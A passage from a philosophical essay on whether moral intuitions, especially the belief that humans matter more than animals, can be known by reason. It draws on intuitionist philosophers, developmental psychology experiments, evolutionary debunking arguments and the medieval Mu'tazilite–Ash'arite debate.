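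"Killing a newborn is worse than killing a pig" may be more like the claim about smoking. If it is true because of the life the newborn has ahead of her, we need to know some facts about babies and pigs to be justified in believing it. If it is true simply because she is human, it could be self-evident, but then it is hard to say what someone like Singer has failed to understand.

### How understanding could be enough

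That difficulty is part of a general problem for intuitionists. Anyone who understands the sentence "a vixen is a female fox" can see that it is true, because its truth depends only on what its words mean. Philosophers call such truths analytic. Ross's claims about duty do not seem to be analytic, since Sidgwick knew what "promise" and "ought" mean and still did not find it self-evident that we ought to keep promises. Intuitionists therefore have to explain how understanding these claims could be enough to justify believing them.

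Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, self-evidence, and understanding*, argues that understanding a claim cannot justify believing it unless the claim is analytic. To justify any other belief, we need something that makes it more likely to be true, and understanding it does not do this. If you ask someone why she believes that pleasure is better than agony, "because I understand it" would be a very strange answer.

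Audi answers this sort of worry with a richer account of understanding. He holds that someone who adequately understands a proposition directly grasps the concepts and relations that make it true. For example, if burning a person with a red-hot poker would cause excruciating pain, this is a moral reason not to do it. He thinks the concept of a moral reason contains the idea that avoiding pain is one, although the claim is not analytic. The example is persuasive, but it would be just as persuasive about burning a pig. And if the concepts determine which basic moral claims are true, people who disagree about those claims must have an incomplete grasp of the concepts. Stratton-Lake denies that Sidgwick or G. E. Moore lacked any understanding when they rejected the kind of duty that Ross accepted. That seems right, and Singer seems just as clearly to understand "human being".

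Cora Diamond might disagree, since she thinks that not being food is already part of the concept of a human being. If that is what "human being" means, it is close to analytic that we should not eat Tom. But a doubter can then ask why we should use this concept rather than one that also covers pigs.

### Letting intuitions do the work

Stratton-Lake himself suggests that the intuition justifies the belief, and that intuitionists would do best to stop talking about self-evidence. For this to work, an intuition can't itself be a belief, because believing something does not justify believing it. He points out that intuitions often remain after the belief has gone. It still seems to him that 0.999 recurring is less than 1, although he has seen the proof that they are equal. It could likewise seem to Singer that the newborn matters more, even though he doesn't believe it.

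The American philosopher Michael Huemer builds a theory of justification on such appearances. His principle, phenomenal conservatism, is roughly that if something seems true to you and you believe it for that reason, your belief has some justification, which other evidence can defeat. The principle covers sight and memory as well as ethics. It does not require the appearances to be reliable, so according to Bedke you would be justified in trusting them even if a demon were secretly deceiving you about everything.

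This principle is the easiest way to justify the belief that human beings matter more. If it seems true to a nurse that the baby in her care has a worth no pig could have, she has some reason to believe it, even if she has no answer to Singer. But if it seems to Singer that species is as irrelevant as race, he has some reason to believe that too. The principle supports both starting points and does not settle who should change their mind. Some philosophers therefore add that the process behind an intuition must be reliable, but this would help only if we could find out which of the two processes is reliable.

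Huemer is more suspicious of intuitions that culture or evolution may have shaped, that serve our interests or that come with strong emotion. The belief that humans matter more has most of these features. Huemer prefers formal intuitions, for example that whatever is better than the second-best of three options must also be better than the worst. But these don't imply anything about who counts.

John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau make a more ambitious proposal in their book *The Moral Universe* (2024). As Bedke describes it, they follow Price in thinking that reason can grasp the essences of kinds of act. On this view, we can see, for example, that protecting one's children from lethal danger is by its nature something there is strong moral reason to do. If this is right, it helps to answer Stratton-Lake, because a person who grasps the nature of an act would be relying on more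 than the meaning of a word.

Applied to human worth, the proposal might be that killing a human being is by its nature something we have strong reason not to do. Many people would accept that, but it does not show that killing a human being is worse than killing a pig, which may also be wrong by its nature. To reach that conclusion, we would have to see how strong each reason is and that the difference comes from species. Also, although grasping an essence guarantees truth, we can seem to grasp one and be wrong, and the two can feel exactly the same. The nurse and Singer could each claim to have grasped the nature of the case, and at least one of them would be wrong.

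### When careful thinkers disagree

Moral philosophers go on disagreeing after decades of thought, though we might expect everyone who understood a self-evident truth to accept it. Samuel Clarke blamed stupidity or corruption for doubts about self-evident truths, but it is hard to believe that Sidgwick was stupid or corrupt. Price offered the more generous explanation that intuition can be faint as well as clear. On Audi's definition, understanding a self-evident truth *justifies* believing it but does not force anyone to believe it, so people can disagree about it. But someone in a disagreement cannot tell from this definition whether she is the one who has seen the truth.

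Intuitionists also argue that much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about non-moral facts. Two people may disagree about boiling lobsters alive because only one of them thinks lobsters feel pain. This does not explain the dispute about human worth very well, since people can agree on what a pig feels and still disagree about killing it.

Another reply is that people often accept the same moral reasons but weigh them differently. This fits better. Most of Singer's opponents agree that a pig's suffering is a reason not to cause it, but think that reason is weaker than a similar one about a child. Ross, however, denied that the weight of our duties is self-evident. "Humans matter more" is a claim about weight, so by his standards it is probably an opinion, though it may be a reasonable one. (He did think it clear that the duty not to harm is generally stricter than the duty to help,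 so he may not have applied this rule to every comparison.)

The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares relying on an intuition that others do not share to reading one thermometer from a box of a hundred when we know that some are faulty. Bedke thinks this overstates the problem, because we do not always stop trusting our eyes when someone else reports seeing something different. Most people share the intuition that humans have priority, so the comparison might even help someone who defends that view, but only as much as Wertheimer's appeal to popularity did, because we can consult only human intuitions about it.

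### The charge that anyone may stop anywhere

Ross says of readers who do not see that a promise creates a claim, "I certainly cannot prove it to them." He can only ask them to reflect again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sinnott-Armstrong regards this kind of position as dogmatism, a way of insisting on our most cherished beliefs to avoid having to defend them. If Ross may accept the duty to keep promises without proof, a slave owner can apparently accept the superiority of his own race in the same way. Sextus Empiricus made much the same complaint, arguing that if one person may assume something without proof, an opponent may assume the opposite.

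Intuitionists can answer that they do not accept every stopping point, because an intuition gives only a defeasible justification. There are several reasons to reject the slave owner's conviction. It suits his interests and usually relies on false beliefs about other people's minds. It also fails Sidgwick's fourth test, since the people he has enslaved deny it and he has no good reason to trust their judgement less than his own.

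Sinnott-Armstrong also argues that self-interest, emotion and disagreement distort so many moral judgements that we should not rely on any of them without independent confirmation. If he is right, a justified moral belief always depends on an inference. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow reply that we may only need to confirm that these influences are absent in a particular case, and then the intuition can justify the belief again. This seems possible for many intuitions about promises between strangers. It is much harder for the belief that people may kill pigs for food, because most people who judge the question eat pork.

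The most common reply to the charge of dogmatism is that logic and perception also have starting points that we accept without argument. Lewis Carroll's story of the tortoise shows that adding premises cannot make someone draw a conclusion, and we cannot check our eyesight without relying on our senses. Ross says we have no justification for trusting our reason in mathematics and distrusting it in ethics. He thinks we learn general duties the way children learn arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually sees that two and two must make four. Similarly, we recognize that we should keep one promise and then another, until we see that promises as such create a claim.

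This reply shows that a belief can be reasonable without an argument behind it, which answers anyone who rejects moral intuitions merely for lacking an argument. But moral intuitions are harder to check than mathematical beliefs or perceptions. Mathematicians mostly agree about what follows from their axioms, and people can check what they see by touching it or asking someone else to look. Ross himself notes that a scientist can turn from common opinion to observation, while in ethics we have no more direct access to the facts than thinking about them. We can check a moral intuition only against other moral intuitions. That may be good enough where they mostly agree, as they do about promises, but they conflict in the case of the newborn and the pig.

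### Whether this counts as reason alone

Sidgwick and Ross both believed they were using reason. Some philosophers would disagree. Antti Kauppinen, for example, thinks that substantive moral intuitions are emotions, such as indignation, in which something appears to be unjust. Even if they were using reason, justification by reason alone requires premises that any reasoner must accept, and most of theirs do not meet this standard. An egoist who thinks that each person should pursue only his own good can reject Sidgwick's principle of benevolence without contradicting himself. Ross thought the duty to keep promises was self-evident, but Sidgwick had doubted this. Their insights may still give them knowledge, but cannot compel someone who doubts their premises to agree.

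Sidgwick's principle of justice comes closest to being self-evident. If a man says an act is right for him but would be wrong for someone exactly like him in exactly the same circumstances, he seems not to understand what "right" means. However, a farmer can accept this principle and go on killing pigs, because he thinks being human is a reasonable ground for treating newborns differently from pigs. Singer also accepts the principle but thinks species is not a reasonable ground. They would need a further premise to settle their disagreement, and neither has one that the other must accept.

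## Experiments and evolutionary arguments on the belief that humans matter more

Sidgwick warned that custom and strong feeling can both be mistaken for moral insight, so anyone who relies on the intuition that humans matter more has reason to ask where it comes from. Psychologists have begun to investigate this, mostly by asking people whom they would save in an emergency. Their experiments show how people judge, but establishing whether those judgements are true takes a further argument.

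### Sinking boats and runaway trolleys

Wilks and Caviola (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, told children aged five to nine that two boats were sinking, one carrying people and the other carrying dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to a hundred. The children could save one boat or say that they couldn't decide. The main study analysed answers from 207 children and from 222 American adults, who answered the same questions online. Of the children, 71% saved a hundred dogs rather than one person, while 61% of the adults saved the person. The abstract's claim that "almost all" adults did so is too strong for dogs. The pattern remained when the researchers left out children who would save ten plates rather than a person, so the children were not just picking the larger number.

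To check whether the children were only reporting which passengers they liked, Wilks and Caviola ran a second study asking 61 children and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The children favoured humans slightly more than in the first study, but still much less than adults did.

Paruzel-Czachura (2024) used a different task in Poland. A runaway trolley was heading for a fork in the track, with Lego people on one branch and Lego dogs or chimpanzees on the other. The study compared 170 children aged six to nine with 178 adults. The children pointed to the branch the trolley should take, while the adults saw photographs of the figures. The table shows the choices between one human and one animal in the two countries.

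| | Children saving the human | Children saving the animal | Adults saving the human | Adults saving the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, dog | 35% | 28% | 85% | 8% |
| United States, pig | 57% | 18% | 93% | 3% |
| Poland, dog | 58% | 42% | 83% | 17% |
| Poland, chimpanzee | 72% | 28% | 89% | 11% |

The remaining Americans could not decide. The Polish adults did not have that option, and only one Polish child used it.

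Paruzel-Czachura also asked who should get a snack that humans, dogs and chimpanzees all love. Among the children, 71% chose the dog, as did 61% of the adults. The adults may have chosen the dog because they thought a person can get her own snack. Choices in these tasks can reflect affection or a sense of who needs help, as well as beliefs about moral status, so this result doesn't show that most Polish adults think dogs matter more than people.

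In both countries, the nine-year-olds answered much like the youngest children, which suggests that the change comes later. McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The development of speciesism*, compared 479 people in three age groups and found that children aged nine to eleven were still less speciesist than people aged 18 to 21, and less likely to classify farm animals as food. Wilks and Caviola suggest that young people absorb the idea of human superiority as they learn how adults use animals. City children mostly meet animals as pets and cartoon characters, and many do not know where meat comes from. McGuire, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *The development of humans' moral views of other animals*, also relate adults' judgements to the use of animals as a resource. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments followed the same children as they grew up. Some of the difference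 could be generational, since older American adults favoured humans over dogs more than younger ones did.

### Species or mental ability?

The American children and adults gave similar ratings to each other when asked how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, but the two groups made very different choices. This is evidence against the explanation that adults favour humans because they think humans have better minds.

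In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) separated species from intelligence with a story about a magical snowfall that made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them could feel pain equally. The participants were 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. Group scores ranged from −1, if everyone saved the person, to 1, if everyone saved the monkey. When a clever person and an equally clever monkey were in danger, adults averaged about −0.6 in both countries, while children averaged −0.14 in the United States and −0.18 in Spain. Adults therefore seem to give more weight than children to species itself.

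The Spanish participants also chose between one person and five monkeys. In this case, children and adults no longer differed significantly, and the adults had no strong preference for the person. When the person and the monkeys were equally clever, the adults leaned slightly towards the monkeys. This contrasts with the American adults who saved one person rather than a hundred dogs, and suggests that how strongly people prioritise humans depends a good deal on the task.

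*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies that analysed answers from 1,919 American adults. In the first, people read about humans with cognitive disabilities and chimpanzees whose mental abilities matched theirs. One human and one chimpanzee had a fatal disease, and there was medicine for only one. When both had the lower level of ability, 77% said that one should save the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher level and the human the lower, 66% still chose the human and 14% the chimpanzee. A second study used hypothetical chimpanzees with human or superhuman intelligence. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent than the human, 53% chose the human, 29% chose the chimpanzee, and the rest thought either choice equally right. Mental ability therefore made some difference, but species mattered more to most people.

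Cohen and Scanlon think that Tom has full moral status, despite his disability, because he belongs to a kind that can normally reason. To find out whether people think this way, Caviola and colleagues invented extraterrestrials called Atlans. They told some participants that Atlans are typically as intelligent as humans, and others that Atlans are typically no more intelligent than monkeys. On Cohen's view, an Atlan with limited abilities should matter more if most Atlans are intelligent, but participants' judgments did not differ significantly between the two groups. A moral principle can be correct even if few people follow it, so this result does not refute Cohen, but he cannot claim to be explaining what most people already believe.

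Shelly Kagan's suggestion that most people are "modal personists" does not fit the results well either. It implies that an intelligent human and an equally intelligent Atlan matter equally, since both are persons, but the average participant favoured the human.

In another study, people read about trapped humans and chimpanzees of similar ability, with only one rescuer who could bring them food. Of those who read about a human rescuer, 79% said that he should feed the humans. But 60% of those who read about a chimpanzee rescuer said that it should feed the chimpanzees. Many people thus seem to think that everyone should look after their own kind, which is a form of partiality rather than a belief that humans have special worth. Bernard Williams held a similar view.

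Some participants did seem to hold the stronger belief. In a study with Atlans as intelligent as humans, 56% said a human should save a human rather than an Atlan, but only 40% said an Atlan should save an Atlan rather than a human. Religious participants were no more likely than others to favour humans in this way.

These experiments come from a few Western countries. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 communities. Most thought that animals have thoughts and feelings, but in 31 of the communities, a child of average age was most likely to say that animals do not think as humans do. Neldner and colleagues did not ask whom people would save. But if children believe so early that human minds are unique, and strong human priority appears only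 later, believing in human uniqueness is probably not enough to make people put humans first. *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness*, an analysis of surveys from many countries, found that about 35% of people put humans before nature and at least 25% put nature before humans. Valuing nature is different from valuing an individual animal, but these results are a reason not to assume that human priority is universal.

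### Order effects in philosophers

Philosophers often hope that careful reflection will remove irrelevant influences on judgment. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by comparing 324 professional philosophers with other academics and people outside universities. In one scenario, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. The effect was about as large in philosophers as in everyone else.

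The order of the cases also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because the order in which people happen to consider cases can influence the theory they reach.

In a second paper, from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the scenario. This did not reduce the effect, and neither did expertise on the issue in question. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) tested expert ethicists for five well-known biases and found them prone to some, though in some cases slightly less than laypeople. Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2016) estimated from earlier studies that wording and order leave roughly four in five judgements unchanged.

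None of this work was about the newborn and the pig. A small influence can tip a judgement when someone is nearly undecided, but the American adults chose one human over one pig by 93% to 3%. Wilks and Caviola had also put the questions in random order. Order effects therefore give little reason to distrust that judgement. They matter more for close cases, such as whether to save a human or a more intelligent chimpanzee. They also weaken the argument that a conviction must be sound because it has survived years of professional thought.

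### What the causes of a belief can show

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its causes have no connection with whether it is true. It does not show that the belief is false. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you learned that you believed this only because of the pill, you would no longer have good reason to believe it, although Napoleon did lose. You could then look up who won the battle, but you cannot check a moral belief in the same way.

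Guy Kahane, a philosopher who also worked on the experiments with boats, points out that such an argument needs two premises, first that the belief has a particular cause, and second that this kind of cause does not track the truth. Experiments can support the first premise, but no experiment about whom people save can establish the second.

Suppose adults learned to put humans first from a society that eats pigs. Learning this late does not discredit the belief, since people also learn late that slavery is wrong. A debunking argument must also claim that society would have taught the belief whether or not it was true. This claim is fairly easy to accept for the belief that people may kill pigs for food, because almost everyone who taught it enjoyed the meat. François Jaquet has offered debunking arguments of this sort. One starts from the discomfort people feel when they care about animals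 but also eat them, which they can relieve by deciding that animals matter less. Another starts from tribalism, our tendency to favour whatever group we belong to.

### Street's dilemma

The American philosopher Sharon Street presents a much more general argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism, the view that some truths about value do not depend on what anyone values. She first claims that natural selection has strongly influenced our values. For example, people who saw a reason to look after their children probably left more descendants than people who did not. She then argues that realists have two ways to explain how this influence is related to the truths they believe in, and that both are bad.

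They can say there is no relation, in which case natural selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course. You might arrive, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence.

Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value, because grasping it helped them to survive. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. Parents who care for their children leave more descendants whether or not it is true that they ought to, so the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation. Eyesight is different, because we cannot explain why seeing lions helped our ancestors without mentioning that there were lions.

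Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what we value, not that we know nothing about value.

Applying the dilemma to favouring one's own species takes care, because animals do not evolve to help their species as such. Male lions, for example, often kill other males' cubs. But our ancestors did benefit from helping relatives and cooperating with those who could return a favour, all of whom were human, and from eating animals. Caviola and colleagues speculate that human priority grew out of ordinary favouritism towards one's own group, because even a foreigner seems like a member of that group when compared with a chimpanzee.

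If that is right, a realist who chooses the first option must accept that we would believe humans matter more even if pigs mattered just as much. Pigs that could think about morality would probably believe that pigs matter more. A realist who chooses the second must say that our ancestors did well because they noticed that humans matter more. But sharing food with neighbours and eating pigs would have helped them just as much if they had been wrong.

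The experiments with children, however, suggest that any inherited tendency to favour humans is weak and that adults acquire most of theirs from culture. Street's dilemma would then apply directly only to the inherited tendency, and a critic would need a separate argument about culture, such as Jaquet's.

Street's own conclusion also does little to help Peter Singer. If what is valuable depends on what people value, a farmer whose considered values put humans first may be making no mistake by his own standards, and the same is true of Singer. On Street's view, each could look for inconsistencies in the other's values, but neither could appeal to any further fact.

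### Does the argument also undermine its users?

An evolutionary argument against human priority has to rely on other moral beliefs, which also have evolutionary explanations. Animals that did not mind injury would have been less likely to survive, so it is hardly surprising that their descendants think pain is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that humans matter more, it also seems to discredit the belief that a pig's pain is bad, and without that belief the case against factory farming is weak. Street can accept this result, because she thinks it follows only if realism is true. Singer is now a realist, so he needs to show why the argument does not also discredit his own premises.

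### Third factors

In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), the Israeli philosopher David Enoch tries to escape the dilemma by suggesting that a third factor explains why our moral beliefs match moral truths. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, so it inclined us to believe that things which promote survival are good. If his assumption is right, many of those beliefs are true, although their truth played no part in causing them. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation because something other than the beliefs and the truths accounts for the match between them.

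Critics object that Enoch assumes a moral truth to explain how we could know moral truths. His defenders can reply, as intuitionists do, that we cannot check our eyesight without relying on it either. This is a reasonable defence of moral belief in general.

Enoch's argument gives much less support to the belief that humans matter more. Its assumption that survival is good applies to pigs as well as people. To explain why we are right to believe that humans matter more, Enoch would have to assume that human survival is better than pig survival, which is the belief in dispute. A pig capable of reasoning could assume instead that pig survival is better, and argue in the same way that evolution had led pigs to believe correctly that they matter more.

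The American philosopher Erik Wielenberg offers a version about rights. In *Robust Ethics* (2014), he suggests that certain mental abilities give a being rights, and that nobody could believe she had rights without having those abilities. So anyone who believes she has rights is correct, and this is no coincidence, because evolution gave her the abilities that make the belief both possible and true.

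Wielenberg's explanation works only if these abilities do give a being rights, which Kant and Gewirth tried to prove and Wielenberg assumes. Even then, it shows only that Ruth is right about herself and others with the same abilities, who might include Martians. It does not show that she is right about her newborn daughter Ada, who cannot believe that she has rights, or about Tom, who perhaps cannot either. Nor does it show that the pig has no rights, because a being might have rights for some other reason.

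### Keeping the impartial axiom and discarding the rest

Singer and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek want to debunk some intuitions and keep others. They set out the argument in a 2012 article and in their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They hold that an intuition is most trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

1. It seems self-evident after careful reflection.
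2. Other careful thinkers have reached it independently.
3. There is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or of some other process that does not track the truth.

Intuitions that favour oneself, one's family or one's group fail the third condition, because natural selection can easily explain them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that all three conditions are met by Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than any other's. A creature that gave strangers' good the same weight as its own would probably leave few descendants, so evolution is unlikely to have given us the axiom directly. They think we grasp it through reason. The ability to reason evolved because it solved practical problems, but it also lets us reach conclusions with no survival value, as in advanced mathematics.

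They apply the same conditions to every intuition, so they are not just listing the ones they like. It is less clear that these conditions pick out the intuitions they want.

Kahane objects that the axiom requires giving equal weight to everyone's good but doesn't specify what is good. Singer and de Lazari-Radek need to add that pain is bad and pleasure good, and few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution. They might answer that selection only had to make animals avoid pain, not make anyone believe that pain is bad, and that we can learn it is bad from how it feels. This reply has some force. But Ruth can defend her belief that Ada matters more than a stranger's child in the same way, since selection only had to make mothers protect their babies, not make them hold such beliefs. If the reply works for the belief about pain, it seems to work for Ruth's belief too, unless how pain feels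 is a kind of evidence that her love for Ada is not.

Some evidence also counts against Singer's argument that reasoning leads towards impartiality, widening moral concern from family and tribe to all humanity and then to animals. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which children's moral circle narrows as they grow up. In one, younger children in five countries thought that even a stranger must help a child who is hungry or has fallen. Older children in Germany and the United States thought that only parents must. Older children in India and Japan generally kept the wider view, and those in Uganda held it even more strongly than younger ones. Culture seems to explain these differences better than any general growth in reasoning does. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people gave humans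 more priority over animals when asked to think deliberatively than when asked to think emotionally.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that a five-year-old who saves the dog has not grasped Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence and may simply like dogs, and that people who deliberate briefly in a survey may mostly be remembering what they were taught. Both points are fair, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer then need a way to tell reasoning from remembering, and it must also work for philosophers who first learned the axiom in a lecture.

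The third condition is the most problematic. Natural selection is unlikely to favour spending money and effort on Tom, who will probably never have children or be able to return the help. The belief that his life matters as much as Ruth's is therefore about as hard to explain by evolution as the axiom of benevolence. If the lack of an evolutionary explanation supports the axiom, it should also support this belief, which Singer rejects.

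He could answer that people care about Tom because their favouritism towards their own group extends to anyone who looks human. But a critic can explain the axiom similarly. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people benefit from showing others that they are fair, since this attracts partners, and a taste for fairness might extend to beings who could never be partners, such as pigs. Both explanations are speculative. The axiom and the belief about Tom both fail the third condition if explanations like these are enough to discredit an intuition, and both pass if they are not.

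## The Islamic debate on whether right and wrong can be known without revelation

Medieval Muslim theologians also tried to separate moral insight from feeling and custom, because they disagreed about whether people could know right from wrong before a prophet told them. The Mu'tazilites, a school that began in Basra in the eighth century, held that people can know by reason that some acts are good or evil, whether or not God has said anything about them. The Ash'arites, who followed the former Mu'tazilite al-Ash'ari (d. 935 or 936), held that acts become obligatory or forbidden only through God's command, so nobody could know of any obligation without revelation.

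Both schools accepted the Qur'an. As Moad (2021) explains in *Al-Ghazali's Ethics and Natural Law Theory*, the Mu'tazilites agreed that rites of worship were an exception, since no one could know by reason alone how to pray or when to fast. The dispute was about acts such as lying, stealing and thanking someone for a kindness.

### What people know without scripture

'Abd al-Jabbar (d. 1025), chief judge of the Persian city of Rayy, is the Mu'tazilite whose arguments survive most fully. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 6.3, "Revelation and Reason"*, he thought every sane adult knows immediately that wrongdoing and ingratitude to a benefactor are evil. He put this knowledge in the same class as sense perception and the rules of logic. He attributed this knowledge to reason, as Price and Ross later did, but it is closer to intuition.

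"Injustice is evil" looks like one of Sidgwick's sham-axioms, true only because "injustice" already means something evil. 'Abd al-Jabbar avoided most of this problem by defining injustice as undeserved harm that neither brings a greater benefit nor prevents a greater harm. "Undeserved" is still a moral word, but the claim now has some content. It also applies to any being that can be harmed, human or not.

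'Abd al-Jabbar argued that people who reject every prophet, and even materialists who deny that God exists, know that injustice is evil. If "evil" meant only "forbidden by God", they could not know this. The Ash'arites could answer that unbelievers pick up such beliefs from custom or from the religions of their neighbours. Even if 'Abd al-Jabbar is right about what unbelievers know, they could still be wrong about what makes injustice evil.

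Another argument concerns a man who will get the same coin whether he lies or tells the truth. 'Abd al-Jabbar thought the man would tell the truth. Since he gains nothing extra by it, he must be responding to something bad about lying. 'Abd al-Jabbar then applied this to God, who never has a motive to lie because he knows that lying is evil and needs nothing.

'Abd al-Jabbar thought that revelation depends on reason's ability to know right and wrong independently. If reason could not establish that God does not deceive, nobody could rule out that God had worked miracles for an impostor, and so nobody could trust any scripture.

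### Avicenna's person created all at once

The philosopher Avicenna (d. 1037), who belonged to neither school, doubted that the intellect alone knows right from wrong. In a passage translated in Mattila's *The Eudaimonist Ethics of al-Fārābī and Avicenna* (2022), he asks us to imagine a person created all at once with a complete intellect but no education or moral feelings. She would see that the whole is greater than the part, but she would not assert that stealing or lying is bad. She might not know such claims, or might hesitate over them.

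Avicenna also gave a version that readers can try themselves, which Ehterami (2025) quotes in *The Viewpoints of Some Great Islamic Philosophers and Theologians*. Avicenna says that if you try, you can doubt that justice is good and that lying is reprehensible, but you can't doubt that the whole is greater than its part.

He called moral claims of this sort "widely accepted". He thought people believe them because of their upbringing, or because of compassion, shame and pride, and that the claims may be true or false. One of his examples is that slaughtering animals is bad. He thought most people feel this out of instinctive sympathy, and that religious law turns them away from it. Psychologists found that children put humans before animals much less than adults do, and similarly suggested that this preference is learned.

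If Avicenna is right that a person with no upbringing would hesitate to accept that lying is wrong, then reasoners need not accept it as a premise, and 'Abd al-Jabbar has not justified it by reason alone. The claim could still be self-evident, because someone who has never been hurt, deceived or dependent on anyone may not adequately understand what a lie does. We are also only guessing that this person would hesitate, and everyone making that guess has had an upbringing.

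Mattila points out that Avicenna thought the highest human good, the perfection of the intellect, followed from truths about the soul and the universe. Avicenna also thought that people could reach sound moral opinions by reasoning from such truths, so he was not a general sceptic about morality. Bouhafa (2021), in *The Dialectics of Ethics*, reads the Arabic philosophers as treating maxims like "justice is good" as universal but not absolute.

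Later philosophers in Iran were divided. The seventeenth-century thinker Lahiji held that reason needs no scripture to know that justice is good, and that denying this is sheer obstinacy. He argued more persuasively that a claim can be both widely accepted and certain. Even if people repeat that justice is good because it keeps the peace, they may also see for themselves that it is true. Lahiji noticed that people who have never thought about the public benefit still judge justice to be good. But Avicenna would say that they learned this as children, and it is hard to attribute his own doubts to obstinacy.

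### Al-Ghazali and the stranger

Al-Ghazali (1058–1111), the best-known Ash'arite, took over Avicenna's thought experiment and added an explanation of why moral judgements feel so certain. He said that people call an act "good" when it serves a purpose and "bad" when it frustrates one, so that the same act can be good for one person and bad for another. As Moad describes it, people lose sight of this in three ways:

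- They call something bad without qualification because it frustrates *their* purposes, and forget the people whose purposes it serves.
- They overlook rare exceptions. Lying usually does harm, so they conclude that it is bad in itself, although a lie might save a prophet from a murderer.
- They react to associations. A man who has been bitten by a snake recoils from a coloured rope.

The point about exceptions is the easiest to answer. According to Ehterami, the twentieth-century Iraqi jurist Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr held that we know by reason that lying, in itself, should not be done, but that this requirement can conflict with others. If telling the truth would betray someone, people may disagree about which requirement matters more. This view is close to Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, and it allows a Mu'tazilite to accept that we should lie to the murderer while still denying that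 lying is morally neutral.

The Mu'tazilites raised a case that was harder for al-Ghazali to answer. A powerful man with no religion comes across a stranger who is about to die. He expects no reward in this life or the next, and helping will only tire him, but he is still inclined to help. The Mu'tazilites concluded that he knows helping is good.

Al-Ghazali replies in *al-Mustasfa*, his book on legal theory, that the man feels sympathy for a fellow human being. The man pictures himself dying while someone walks past, and rescuing the stranger relieves his discomfort. If he has no sympathy, he may want praise. Even if nobody will find out, the thought of a rescue pleases him because he has so often seen rescue and praise go together, much as a lover grows fond of the walls of his beloved's house.

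This is an early and subtle debunking argument. Shihadeh's *Psychology and Ethical Epistemology* describes how al-Ghazali and the later Ash'arite al-Razi traced value judgements to inclinations that "can be unconscious or indirect". But hidden motives make the theory difficult to test, because whenever the Mu'tazilites rule out one motive, al-Ghazali can propose another that is harder to detect. Shihadeh also rejects the common view that the Ash'arites opposed reason in ethics, and thinks they were more innovative than the Mu'tazilites.

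Al-Ghazali also needs to do more than explain what causes the man to judge that rescuing the stranger is good. Sympathy may move the man, but it may also be how he notices that the stranger's death matters. To discredit the judgement, al-Ghazali would have to show that the man would feel the same even if rescuing strangers were not good. Al-Ghazali thinks there is no further fact for the man to notice, because "good" only means "serving a purpose", but the Mu'tazilites reject that definition.

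His explanation fits very well with the rescuer caring less about a drowning sheep. We should expect someone moved by sympathy for his own kind to care less about the sheep, even if it matters just as much. So the argument casts at least as much doubt on the belief that humans matter more as on the belief that we should help strangers.

### Do the two schools even disagree about the judgement?

Al-Ghazali's teacher al-Juwayni (d. 1085) argued that moral truths are not self-evident. As *The Issue of Moral Good and Evil According to al-Juwaini* explains, he thought that people do not dispute what is self-evident, yet the Mu'tazilites and Ash'arites disputed whether moral truths were self-evident. This inference is hasty, since people might all recognize a truth and still disagree about how they know it. The Mu'tazilites made this reply, saying that the Ash'arites knew as well as anyone that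 injustice is evil and were only confused about the source of their knowledge.

Al-Ghazali answered with an example about animals. The Ash'arites believed that God does nothing bad when he causes pain to innocent animals that will never be compensated. The Mu'tazilites thought this would be plainly evil. So the schools disagreed about the judgement itself, not just about where it came from.

The example shows a real disagreement, but the Ash'arites probably reached their view from a theory of injustice rather than by thinking about suffering animals. They held that injustice means interfering with what belongs to someone else, and that everything belongs to God, so nothing God does can be unjust. Mu'tazilites and Ash'arites could each say that the other side's theory had overridden what its holders would otherwise have seen. Sidgwick would have advised both to suspend judgement for a while.

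### Why trust a prophet?

The Mu'tazilites thought that unless people knew some duties before revelation, a prophet could not oblige them to examine his evidence. Suppose he offers evidence that God sent him, and a listener says, "I have no duty to look at your evidence until I know that God has commanded it, and I can't know that until I look." If all duties come from revelation, the prophet seems to have no answer.

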